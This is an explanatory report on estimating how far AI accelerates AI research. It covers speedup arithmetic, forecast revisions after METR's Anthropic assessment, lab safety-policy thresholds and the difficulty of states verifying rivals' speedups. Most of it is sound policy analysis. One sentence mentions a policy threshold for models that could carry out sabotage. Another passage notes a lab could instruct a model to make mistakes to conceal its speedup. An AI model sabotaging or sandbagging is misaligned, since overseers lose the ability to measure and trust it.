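Suppose Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the acceleration. There are at least three ways to calculate how much faster progress is than it would have been without AI, but the answer is not exactly 80%.

The simplest method is to divide up the increase. The pace rose from 1 to 2, and 0.8 of that increase came from AI. Adding 0.8 to the old pace of 1 gives an AI speedup of 1.8x.

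The second way treats the causes as factors that multiply. If progress is 2x as fast and AI's share of the speedup is 80%, AI accounts for 80% of the logarithm, so its factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74x. The other cause, such as a new training method, would account for the remaining factor of about 1.15x. This is a better description if AI speeds up whatever research a lab is doing, including research that uses the new training method.

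The third method starts from the first but calculates the speedup multiplier, which is the lab's actual pace divided by the pace it would have now without AI. If AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the other factors supplied 0.2, and without AI the lab would be going at 1.2 times its old pace. The multiplier is 2/1.2, or 1.67x. The first method's 1.8x is too high as a multiplier because it compares AI's contribution with the lab's old, slower pace. This problem doesn't arise when causes multiply, since 2 divided by 1.15 is again 1.74.

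| Acceleration over the past | Old pace plus 80% of the increase | 80% on a log scale | Pace now ÷ pace now without AI (after a linear split) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.23x | 1.23x |
| 1.9x | 1.72x | 1.67x | 1.61x |
| 2x | 1.8x | 1.74x | 1.67x |
| 3x | 2.6x | 2.41x | 2.14x |

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's figures imply an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x, which is close to all three results for a doubling. The multiplier depends much less on the choice of method than on METR's two estimates. If AI's share were 50% instead of 80%, the multiplier for a doubling would fall to between 1.33x and 1.41x.

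These figures all leave out the help Anthropic already had from AI between March 2024 and October 2025. If AI sped up progress by 10% on average in that period, a multiplier of 1.67x would become about 1.8x. The correction is probably small, because AI tools were much weaker for most of that time.

### The forecasters' response

METR's report immediately affected forecasts. The AI Futures Project had published new forecasts less than three months earlier. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of these, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15x to 1.3x that year.

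Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts within a week. They now focus on when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and the others expected it later. In November, all of them thought it would probably happen during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028. METR's report was the largest of many influences on their revised forecasts.

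They used several methods. Their main model produces many possible histories, each with different assumptions about how AI research works. They kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026, and in the median one the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later, because histories that reached 1.7x gradually had slower growth. Simpler methods gave later dates:

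| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only histories with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's record of how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
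| Extending the labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The forecasters arrived at the February date by treating METR's estimate as fact. Only a few percent of the model's histories had reached 1.7x by November, so they discarded nearly all of the histories and relied on the most extreme ones, which are the wrong ones to keep if the true speedup is 1.3x.

A forecaster could instead treat METR's report as evidence that might be mistaken. Suppose the prior chance of a speedup of at least 1.7x is 4%, and METR would be five times as likely to publish such a report if the speedup were that large as if it were smaller. The chance then rises to 0.04 × 5/(0.04 × 5 + 0.96), or about 17%. It would reach 50% only if the report were 24 times as likely. An acceleration of 1.3x would not have surprised METR, so 24 seems high for the report alone. The forecasters can reasonably reply that the surprise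 made them doubt the model that produced the 4%. They listed several ways the model might have been wrong but reached no firm conclusion about which was to blame.

Their revision depends only partly on what caused the acceleration. If models are improving twice as fast, they will reach a given level of ability sooner whatever the cause, and the method that extends AI's research judgment in a straight line assumes no further acceleration from automation. But the cause matters a lot for what happens next, because an acceleration that comes from AI should grow as AI improves, while one that comes from a new training method may fade.

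### Pretraining loss as a second yardstick

A lab can also track progress without benchmarks, by measuring pretraining loss. Before a model learns to follow instructions or use tools, its developer trains it to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model does this on text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^loss, so a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

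Loss has two advantages over a capability index. It has a natural unit, so researchers don't have to guess how far apart the benchmarks are. Models also can't reach a perfect score, so researchers don't run out of progress to measure.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of its base models' loss on the company's own code. METR then calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

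The usual pattern is for the fall to slow down. Researchers have found that loss follows a scaling law of roughly this form:

loss = E + A/C^α

C is the computing power used in training, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable, and A and α are constants. Suppose α is 0.05 and the removable part of the loss starts at 1. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts that part by 11%, to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71. The improvements shrink from 0.11 to 0.10 to 0.09, although the lab works just as hard for each one. So if a lab's methods and computing power improved at a constant rate, its loss would fall more and more slowly.

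If the law still holds, a sevenfold acceleration means OpenAI's pretraining was gaining more than seven times as many factors of ten a year as before, from some mixture of larger training runs and better methods.

It doesn't follow that OpenAI does research seven times as fast. The fast stretch began in early 2026, so METR was comparing less than a year of progress with a four-year average, and one unusually good model could have a large effect on the result. Suppose loss used to fall by 0.05 a year, and a new method then lowers it by 0.26 in nine months, about seven times the old rate. If progress returned to the old rate for the next nine months, the average over the 18 months would be only about four times the old rate. A small team can also make one discovery by luck, with or without much help from AI.

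The choice of text also affects the ratio, because a model will predict OpenAI's code better if its training data contains more code like it, even if it has not become much better at anything else. The ratio also doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of new methods, staff or chips. Like AECI's 1.9x, it compares a slope with an earlier slope, and turning it into a speedup multiplier still requires estimating how much of the change is due to AI. The two ratios can't be averaged or compared, because they come from different companies and a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed number of index points.

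The measure soon became part of a policy dispute. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested using perplexity to measure this, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the same measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning.

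The first of these objections is serious for anyone measuring a speedup. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so a lab could make its models far better at research without changing its base models' loss. Much of the progress since 2024 seems to have come this way. A lab that agreed to a limit on perplexity could also stop pretraining just short of it and put its remaining effort into reinforcement learning. An unofficial record that nobody is rewarded or punished for would be harder to distort, and loss could still be one measure of progress in pretraining alone.

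Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. He said better algorithms account for most recent gains in capability, although computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His account supports METR's view that larger training runs did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It also fits Tadepalli's argument, since a lab that gets most of its gains from better algorithms needs many chips to find them.

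## Which company thresholds depend on a speedup figure?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that calls for extra precautions if AI speeds up their research by a certain amount. All three policies measure the speedup against a past pace. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, and METR's estimate for the company is almost exactly that.

### Anthropic's threshold

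Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the company's models cross the threshold for automated research if they can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic defines a competitive cost as within a factor of five.

The acceleration test has two parts. First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. Second, it must be plausible that automating research or engineering is a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more chips or general productivity, so that further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

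The baseline is the higher of the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Anthropic sets no minimum duration for the faster pace. It only has to expect a doubling, so a forecast could be enough to meet the threshold.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together amount to a ninefold increase in scale. Two such years amount to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if a lab achieves that in one year. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. AI that helps only with algorithms would therefore have to triple the rate at which they improve.

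Crossing the threshold would not by itself require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep central logs of all critical development work, have AI search them for problems, and pursue ambitious security research. It would also have to get an outside review of any risk report whose public version leaves out important information. It promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but such evidence is hard to get when rivals are close. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including controls that even a company's chief executive could not get around, but says it can't commit to them on its own.

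### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This threshold resembles an increase in staff, and even a large increase in staff can speed up research only slightly. Under Davidson and Houlden's central values, doubling the number of researchers makes research only about 1.2 times as fast.

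The Critical level is much higher. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by sustaining, for several months, a pace at which an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3 takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. By Greenblatt's formula, making overall progress five times as fast would require a labor uplift of about 34x, compared with 5.3x for making it twice as fast.

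The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a level for models whose use has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It doesn't give a number or dates. A separate level covers models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (Critical) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Higher of the expected pace and the best pace over three model generations | 2024 | "Historical rates" |
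| Quantity | Overall AI capabilities | Time to produce a new generation of models | AI progress |
| Size of speedup | 2x | 5x | "Substantially" faster |
| Role of AI | Plausibly a substantial cause | The model causes the improvement | Use of the model leads to the acceleration |
| Required duration | None | Several months | None |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Google's own governance bodies |

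Suppose a lab's progress has doubled and AI caused most of the increase, as METR believes happened at Anthropic. The lab probably meets Google DeepMind's threshold as worded, but it falls far short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. Whether it meets Anthropic's threshold depends on the details.

### Did Anthropic cross its line?

In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that the model's gains were above the earlier trend, but attributed them to factors other than AI's help with research. This was the first time it had to make such an argument. It concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, which it then described as compressing two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

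Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of July 15. In the public version, Anthropic writes that AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2x, and METR calculated 1.97x from one of the main indicators. According to Brinsa, Anthropic also wrote in the private version that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

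The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could easily assume a speedup of 1.3x or 1.5x, and would not guess that the company considered it plausible that it had already passed 2x.

In its review of the report, published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning threshold.

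That same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. A company can be sued for leaving a known risk out of an S-1, so it has good reason to mention one early. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They have to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, but neither has to approve it unless Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its rivals pose similar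 risks.

Anthropic must get outside review of a heavily redacted report if its models have crossed the threshold. The rule is circular because Anthropic decides whether they have, and outsiders can't check that decision without seeing the redacted material. The Trust can demand a review at any time, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested one for the August report. METR saw the private version only as part of its separate acceleration assessment.

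### How the wording affects the answer

Cotra compares Anthropic's current pace with its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The policy also requires progress to be double "the rate we'd expect", which could mean two things. If it means the old trend extended to the present, METR's estimate of a doubling puts Anthropic roughly at the threshold. It could instead mean the pace Anthropic would have now without AI, but with the staff and chips it has since added. Against this counterfactual baseline, if progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the speedup from AI is only about 1.67x. With the same 80% share, Anthropic's progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as in the past for AI alone to have doubled it.

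On this second reading, the attribution test adds almost nothing, because if progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, then AI has caused the doubling. Anthropic seems more likely to have meant a forecast from past trends, since it would otherwise have had little reason to write a separate test of the cause.

The word "fastest" could also lower the figure. METR's baseline period includes part of 2025 when Anthropic's progress was slow. By Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic's models improved about 20% faster from February 2024 to February 2025 than over the longer period to September 2025. Anthropic doesn't define a generation in the threshold's text, but if the Claude 3, 3.5 and 3.7 models count as three generations, that faster year could be the right baseline, and METR's 2x would become roughly 1.7x.

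It is also unclear from the text whether "AI progress" means Anthropic's own progress or the whole industry's. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9x to 1.4x.

Overall capabilities may also be the wrong thing to measure. The August report covers Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. Mowshowitz notes that it scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects that Anthropic deliberately did not train it in many general skills because it was meant for internal work. If so, a lab could build a model that greatly speeds up its research but barely raises the index. The effect would show up in the index only later, when the research had produced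 better general models.

### Who has to prove it?

METR's range of 1.3x to 3x is more than 50 times as wide as the gap between 1.97x and 2x, so more precise arithmetic will not determine whether Anthropic crossed its threshold.

As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 1.3x and 3x, with errors that are symmetrical on a log scale. The central estimate is then 1.97x, and the chance that the true figure is above 2x is about 48%. Even if Anthropic and METR agreed about the evidence, Anthropic could accurately report that it had probably not reached a factor of two, and METR that it plausibly had.

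The verdict then depends on who has to prove what. With the same assumptions, the central estimate at which Anthropic counts as having crossed the line varies by almost a factor of two:

| Rule | Central estimate needed |
|---|---|
| Crossed unless Anthropic can be 90% sure that it hasn't | 1.44x |
| Crossed if more likely than not | 2x |
| Crossed only if somebody can be 90% sure that it has | 2.77x |

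The policy doesn't settle which rule applies. It uses the word "plausible" for the cause of a doubling but not for the doubling itself, which Anthropic has to "observe or expect". This favors the middle rule, and Anthropic's August verdict was defensible under it. But the same policy sets a looser standard for misaligned AI, where the threshold applies as soon as it is plausible that a model could carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Under that standard, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold for the pace of progress by July.

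### The case for keeping the thresholds

A speedup figure is an uncertain basis for a commitment, but the alternatives are not obviously better. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest tests of its models no longer register improvements because the models score so well. A lab that waited for proof that AI could replace its researchers would learn of a dangerous acceleration very late, since a large speedup can come before AI is able to replace them.

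An early warning doesn't need to be accurate if false alarms do little harm. If missing a warning is nine times as bad as raising a false one, it makes sense to act once the chance of having crossed the line exceeds 10%, which corresponds to the first row of the table. For Anthropic, a false alarm would mean little more than an outside review and some precautions it already plans to take. Even a review as long as METR's is a small burden for a company of Anthropic's size. The calculation would be different if crossing the line meant halting development for months.

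A warning is also useful only if the company doesn't change a threshold when its models are about to reach it. Anthropic changed the wording of two thresholds between its February and August reports. It said its April clarification of the research threshold did not significantly change the substance. The more important change was to the threshold for novel biological weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that could substitute for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic acknowledges its models may give attackers significant help, but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold.

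Mowshowitz expects that if a leading lab's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects labs to act on an obvious danger that their rules don't cover. He still wants them to honor thresholds in cases they think shouldn't count, because people under pressure to release a model will always find reasons for an exception. He accepts that companies sometimes need to relax a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But he thinks they should need much stronger evidence to relax a rule when it is about to apply.

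Anthropic writes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences, which would be a partial remedy. For example, it could commit to an outside review when its central estimate reaches 1.5x on a named index, measured against a fixed baseline period. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic already put the speedup at 1.5x or more in its late-September system card for Opus 5.5, so this threshold would have triggered a review well before the S-1.

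Even with a well-defined threshold, a warning can come too late. METR published its review 113 days after the date the August report covers. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, the models improved as much in that time as they previously would have in seven and a half months.

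## Could one state check another's speedup figure?

Anthropic can consult its own records when it decides whether it has crossed a threshold. A government that wants to know how fast AI research is going in a rival country has no such access, and the rival may want to hide the answer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will sabotage each other's AI projects if they feel threatened enough. If they're right, a wrong estimate of a rival's speedup could start a conflict.

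### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They assume that the first state to control superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate all others. A state's rivals would therefore rather disable its AI projects, by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by missile strikes on data centers, than wait for them to succeed. Since every state would expect this response, none would have much to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

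A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack would be obvious. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it needs to recognize a dangerous project while it is still under way.

Hendrycks and colleagues name one danger sign, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research entirely by itself. They mention a tenfold speedup as an illustration, which would fit a decade of AI development into one year, but they don't set a speedup at which a state should act.

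A state would probably want a speedup figure even if it treated full autonomy as the danger sign. Finding out whether people still take part in the research might not settle whether a lab is fully autonomous, since the lab could keep a few researchers just to approve whatever the AI proposed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, raises the same problem for regulators, who would have to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. The pace of research also matters, because a lab where people and AI together sped up progress tenfold would be about as threatening to a rival as one where AI did so alone.

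Critics doubt that one state could find out another's speedup figure. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would mostly watch chips, computing power and data centers, although progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US policymakers with its R1 model, which needed much less infrastructure than American models. Progress may also come in bursts that end before a rival notices them, and a state would have to monitor many labs, some with several sites.

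MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of superintelligence, makes a similar complaint in *Refining MAIM*, calling the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. It also questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated part of this criticism. They want states to develop ways to distinguish destabilizing projects from data centers that only run consumer services. They also expect AI to help with verification later, when dangerous projects may need less computing power. AI Frontiers objects that such tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

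Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argued in reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that states would threaten any project they perceived as an imminent threat to their survival. This is a good answer to the objection that poor visibility would stop states from making threats. But if states act on what they perceive, poor visibility makes them more likely to attack a project that poses no such threat, or to miss one that does.

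### What inspectors would need

Even if the rival lets inspectors in, fear of sabotage gives it a reason to make its research look slow. A company looking for investors may prefer to look fast. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic published unaudited figures on AI-written code days after it filed to go public. Inspectors could learn something by comparing the figures a lab gives them with those it gives investors, because the two sets would probably err in opposite directions.

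A randomized trial would be the easiest method to corrupt. Participants know which tasks they are doing with AI, so staff who want to hide a speedup only have to work slowly on those tasks. The lab could also give them a weaker model than usual, or instruct the model to make mistakes. Inspectors could pick tasks from the lab's real backlog and compare the completion times with those for similar tasks a month earlier. To check for a weaker model, they could give the trial model and the one in daily use the same questions, but only if the lab let them use both. The trial would also require some staff to work without AI, which many developers have refused to do even for pay.

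A survey requires staff who can speak freely to inspectors. A private room isn't enough if employees think their government will find out what they said. A lab could also tell everyone what to answer. Inspectors might suspect coaching if 16 people all gave a speedup between 1.2x and 1.4x, since the 16 people Anthropic surveyed about Opus 4.6 gave answers from 1.3x to 8x. But a government that knew this could assign a more realistic spread of answers. Inspectors would do better to ask for details they could check against logs, such as who designed last week's experiments and which ones failed. Even honest answers may be weak evidence. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, though it didn't suspect anyone of lying.

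Output records are harder to fake if inspectors start early. Inspectors would need the lab's code history from before AI wrote much of the code, and a lab could make its speedup look smaller by forging a history in which people were already very productive. Git, the most widely used system for storing code, offers some protection. It labels each change with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the change and the previous change's fingerprint, so altering an old entry alters every later fingerprint too. Once a lab has given inspectors its latest fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the code, it can't secretly rewrite its history up to that point. But it could have forged the history before handing over the fingerprint, so a state that wants to check a rival's records in 2028 should ask for the fingerprints now.

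The lab could also keep most of its AI-written code in a repository that it doesn't disclose. Inspectors could check for this by asking the lab to repeat part of a training run using only the disclosed code. If the run failed or produced a much worse model, some code would be missing. Even with complete records, inspectors would have to convert the code into a speedup, and Kwa could do this for Anthropic only by assuming what share of their time people used to spend coding.

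To compare a lab with its own past, inspectors would need scores for all of its models, including unreleased ones, and the date when each came into use. If the lab released its older models, it can't easily falsify the early part of the trend, because anyone can test them again. Leading Chinese companies increasingly let people download their models, which makes their early scores straightforward to check. The recent part of the trend is much easier to falsify, because a lab can hide a model it hasn't released. Suppose a lab's scores used to rise by 13 points a year but rose by 26 in the past year, and 8 of those points came from its newest model. If the lab hides that model, the rise appears to be only 18 points, and the acceleration appears to be 1.4x instead of 2x.

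Computing logs could expose a hidden model, because the lab would have to explain what its chips were doing during the undisclosed training run. Inspectors would also need the logs to work out how much of any speedup came from AI and how much from extra chips. A lab that admitted to going faster could still attribute the speedup to new hires or a better training method, and its own staff might honestly disagree about the cause, as Anthropic's did.

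### A willing lab and a domestic evaluator

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are probably the closest anyone has come to such an inspection. The conditions were unusually favorable because METR is an American nonprofit and Anthropic wanted the assessment. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, and Anthropic's own analyses of its speedup. Anthropic also shared forecasts of how a future model would perform.

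This was more than METR had expected, according to Brinsa, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Lorica adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. METR also didn't try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's scores for them. That was reasonable because METR had no particular reason to suspect forgery, but inspectors from a rival state would have to consider it from the start. Even with these advantages, METR thought the true acceleration could be as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x.

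Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to tell readers when evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. But METR writes that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the sensitive information. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

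METR also disclosed that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies, Bot Mutiny reports. Inspectors with a right of entry under a treaty would depend less on a company's goodwill, but the state that signed the treaty could still withdraw from it.

Anthropic was willing to show METR its evidence because it could stop METR from passing it on to competitors. In an inspection between rival states, the inspectors may work for the competitor, and they would still know what they saw even if the final report were redacted. Anthropic didn't want other AI developers to have these details, and it's hard to imagine it handing them to Chinese officials, or a Chinese lab handing its own to American ones.

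A government has more power over its own companies than over foreign ones. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested. A state could use such powers to learn a good deal about the speedup at its own labs, but not to check a rival's claims.

### Why inspections may reveal too much

The same problem has prevented many agreements about weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman ask why states keep paying for arms races when agreeing to limits could save both sides money. They answer that an agreement needs monitoring that shows one side enough to be sure the other is complying, but not so much that it threatens the other's security. If the first state needs more access than the second can safely allow, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would keep it.

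War on the Rocks, a military strategy outlet, applies this argument to AI and adds that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equally strong and vulnerable. States have less reason to settle for equality if the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly.

A speedup figure seems especially hard to verify safely. Inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build better ones, but to confirm that AI has doubled the rate at which a lab's algorithms improve, they would have to look at the improvements themselves. What they learned might then speed up research in their own country and accelerate the race that the inspection was meant to slow.

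The details could also help a state sabotage a rival's research. A description of what limits that research would show the state what to attack. Anthropic's redactions covered what METR had learned about such bottlenecks.

AI labs also use their chips, code and staff for commercial products and may use them for military work, so inspectors measuring a research speedup could learn a lot about both. A country could try to limit this by moving its most advanced research to a separate site, but its rival would then know exactly where that research takes place.

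Espionage avoids the need for an agreement, but it has a similar drawback. AI Frontiers points out that spying on a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its methods. A state that caught a foreign agent copying research files could not tell whether the purpose was to measure its progress or to catch up with it. Each side would also have reason to feed the other false information that understated its own progress.

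### What can outsiders check?

The inputs to AI research are easier to check than how fast it advances. Data centers are large and use a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. The largest training runs keep thousands of chips busy for weeks.

| Source of information | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales, electricity use and satellite images | Roughly how much computing power a country has | What labs use it for |
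| Monitoring of large training runs | The size and dates of the biggest runs | How good the training methods are |
| Logs of how a lab uses its chips | How heavily it relies on AI agents | How much useful work the agents do |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden models or sites, and who does the research | How fast the research would go without AI |
| Espionage | Any of the above | Whether the rival planted the information |

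States could use the first two to verify a limit on computing power or a ban on training runs above a certain size, but not to derive a speedup. Two labs could have equal numbers of chips and researchers, but one gets no help from AI while the other has a labor uplift of 4x. The second lab would make progress 1.75 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, yet a satellite would show two identical data centers with the same electricity use.

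Outsiders can misjudge even the inputs. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has said that public estimates of the computing power behind the company's models have typically been too high. Anthropic is an American company that publishes a lot about its models and sells access to them. Estimates of a secret project in another country are likely to be less accurate.

A verified limit on chips might make the speedup matter less, if labor is a poor substitute for computing power and research can't go much faster without more experiments. If labor is a good substitute, a lab could keep speeding up with the chips it has. Economists haven't settled which is the case, so states that relied on a chip limit would be taking a risk.

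The most informative of these records would show how a lab divides its chips between training runs, experiments and AI agents that assist its researchers. OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share running coding models, which suggests that this division can change greatly. But inspectors would need to know what the agents were working on, because an agent that debugs research code can look much like one that serves a paying customer, and a lab could mislabel the work. METR had not finished even a planned check of how Anthropic split its computing power between safety and capabilities when Anthropic withdrew it.

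A lab's staff can report things that no instrument would detect, such as a model the lab left off its list. One credible whistleblower could discredit an entire set of records. But staff would be less useful for estimating the speedup itself, since they don't know how fast they would have worked without AI.

These sources wouldn't help all states equally. AI Frontiers considers Western labs easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, because American labs have poor security and an authoritarian government can watch its own people more freely. China might therefore have a fairly good idea of American progress while the United States was guessing about China's. The less informed side would have more reason to assume the worst.

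### Neutral inspectors and sealed analysis

Inspectors from countries without leading AI labs could get around the problem of secrecy by reading all the evidence and publishing only their verdict. Both states would have to trust them, and both would have a strong motive to recruit or spy on them. Good candidates would also be scarce, because most people who understand frontier research well enough to judge it work for a leading lab or could get a job at one. Inspectors who later joined a lab would take what they had learned with them.

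Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI verifiers that preserve confidentiality. A verifier could examine a lab's records inside a sealed facility and report only whether the speedup exceeded an agreed figure, which would reveal almost nothing about the lab's methods. The two states could also run the verifier on both of their labs and release the results at the same moment, so neither had to go first.

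Each state would need to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the verifier and that the records were genuine. They would also have to agree on the calculation beforehand. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on one assumption about how hard the benchmarks were. So one state could insist on an assumption that put the estimate well below a 2x threshold, while the other insisted on one that put it well above, and neither would be obviously wrong.

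Sealed analysis also works best for questions that a computer can settle. A verifier could easily calculate the slope of a lab's scores. AI's share of the acceleration is harder to settle this way, because METR's figure of roughly 80% was a subjective judgment. Rival states are unlikely to accept such a judgment from a machine, especially if they can't see the reasons for it.

Verifying that labs had stopped would be easier than checking a speedup figure. To check a pause in large training runs, inspectors only need to establish that the runs aren't happening, not how fast research would have gone without AI. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said that it would slow down or pause only if other labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Labs could still improve their algorithms with small experiments during a pause in large runs, so the pause would limit progress without ending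 it.

### How often would a 2x trigger be wrong?

Suppose that states overcome these obstacles and get an estimate as good as METR's. We can again assume a 90% chance that the truth lies between 1.3x and 3x, with errors that are symmetrical on a log scale, although METR itself attached no probability to this range. The standard deviation of the error, in logarithms, is then

σ = (ln 3 − ln 1.3)/(2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.254

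The 1.645 is there because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its center. With an error of this size, if a state has promised to act at 2x and the estimate is 2x, there is a 50% chance that the true figure is below that threshold. There is about a one in eight chance that it is below 1.5x, and a one in eighteen chance that it is above 3x.

We can also start from the true speedup and ask how often an inspection would set off the trigger:

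| True speedup | Chance that the estimate reaches 2x | Chance that it reaches 3x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 13% | 0.3% |
| 2x | 50% | 6% |
| 3x | 94% | 50% |
| 5x | Over 99% | 98% |

No trigger avoids both false alarms and misses. A higher trigger almost eliminates false alarms about a lab with a 1.5x speedup, but it misses a lab with a 3x speedup half the time.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. If a state carried out 20 inspections over several years, and the rival's true speedup was 1.5x in 19 of them and a dangerous 3x in the other, a trigger at 2x would produce on average about 2.5 false alarms (19 × 0.13) and 0.94 real ones. More than 70% of the alarms would be false, even though the inspection flags a lab at 3x 94% of the time.

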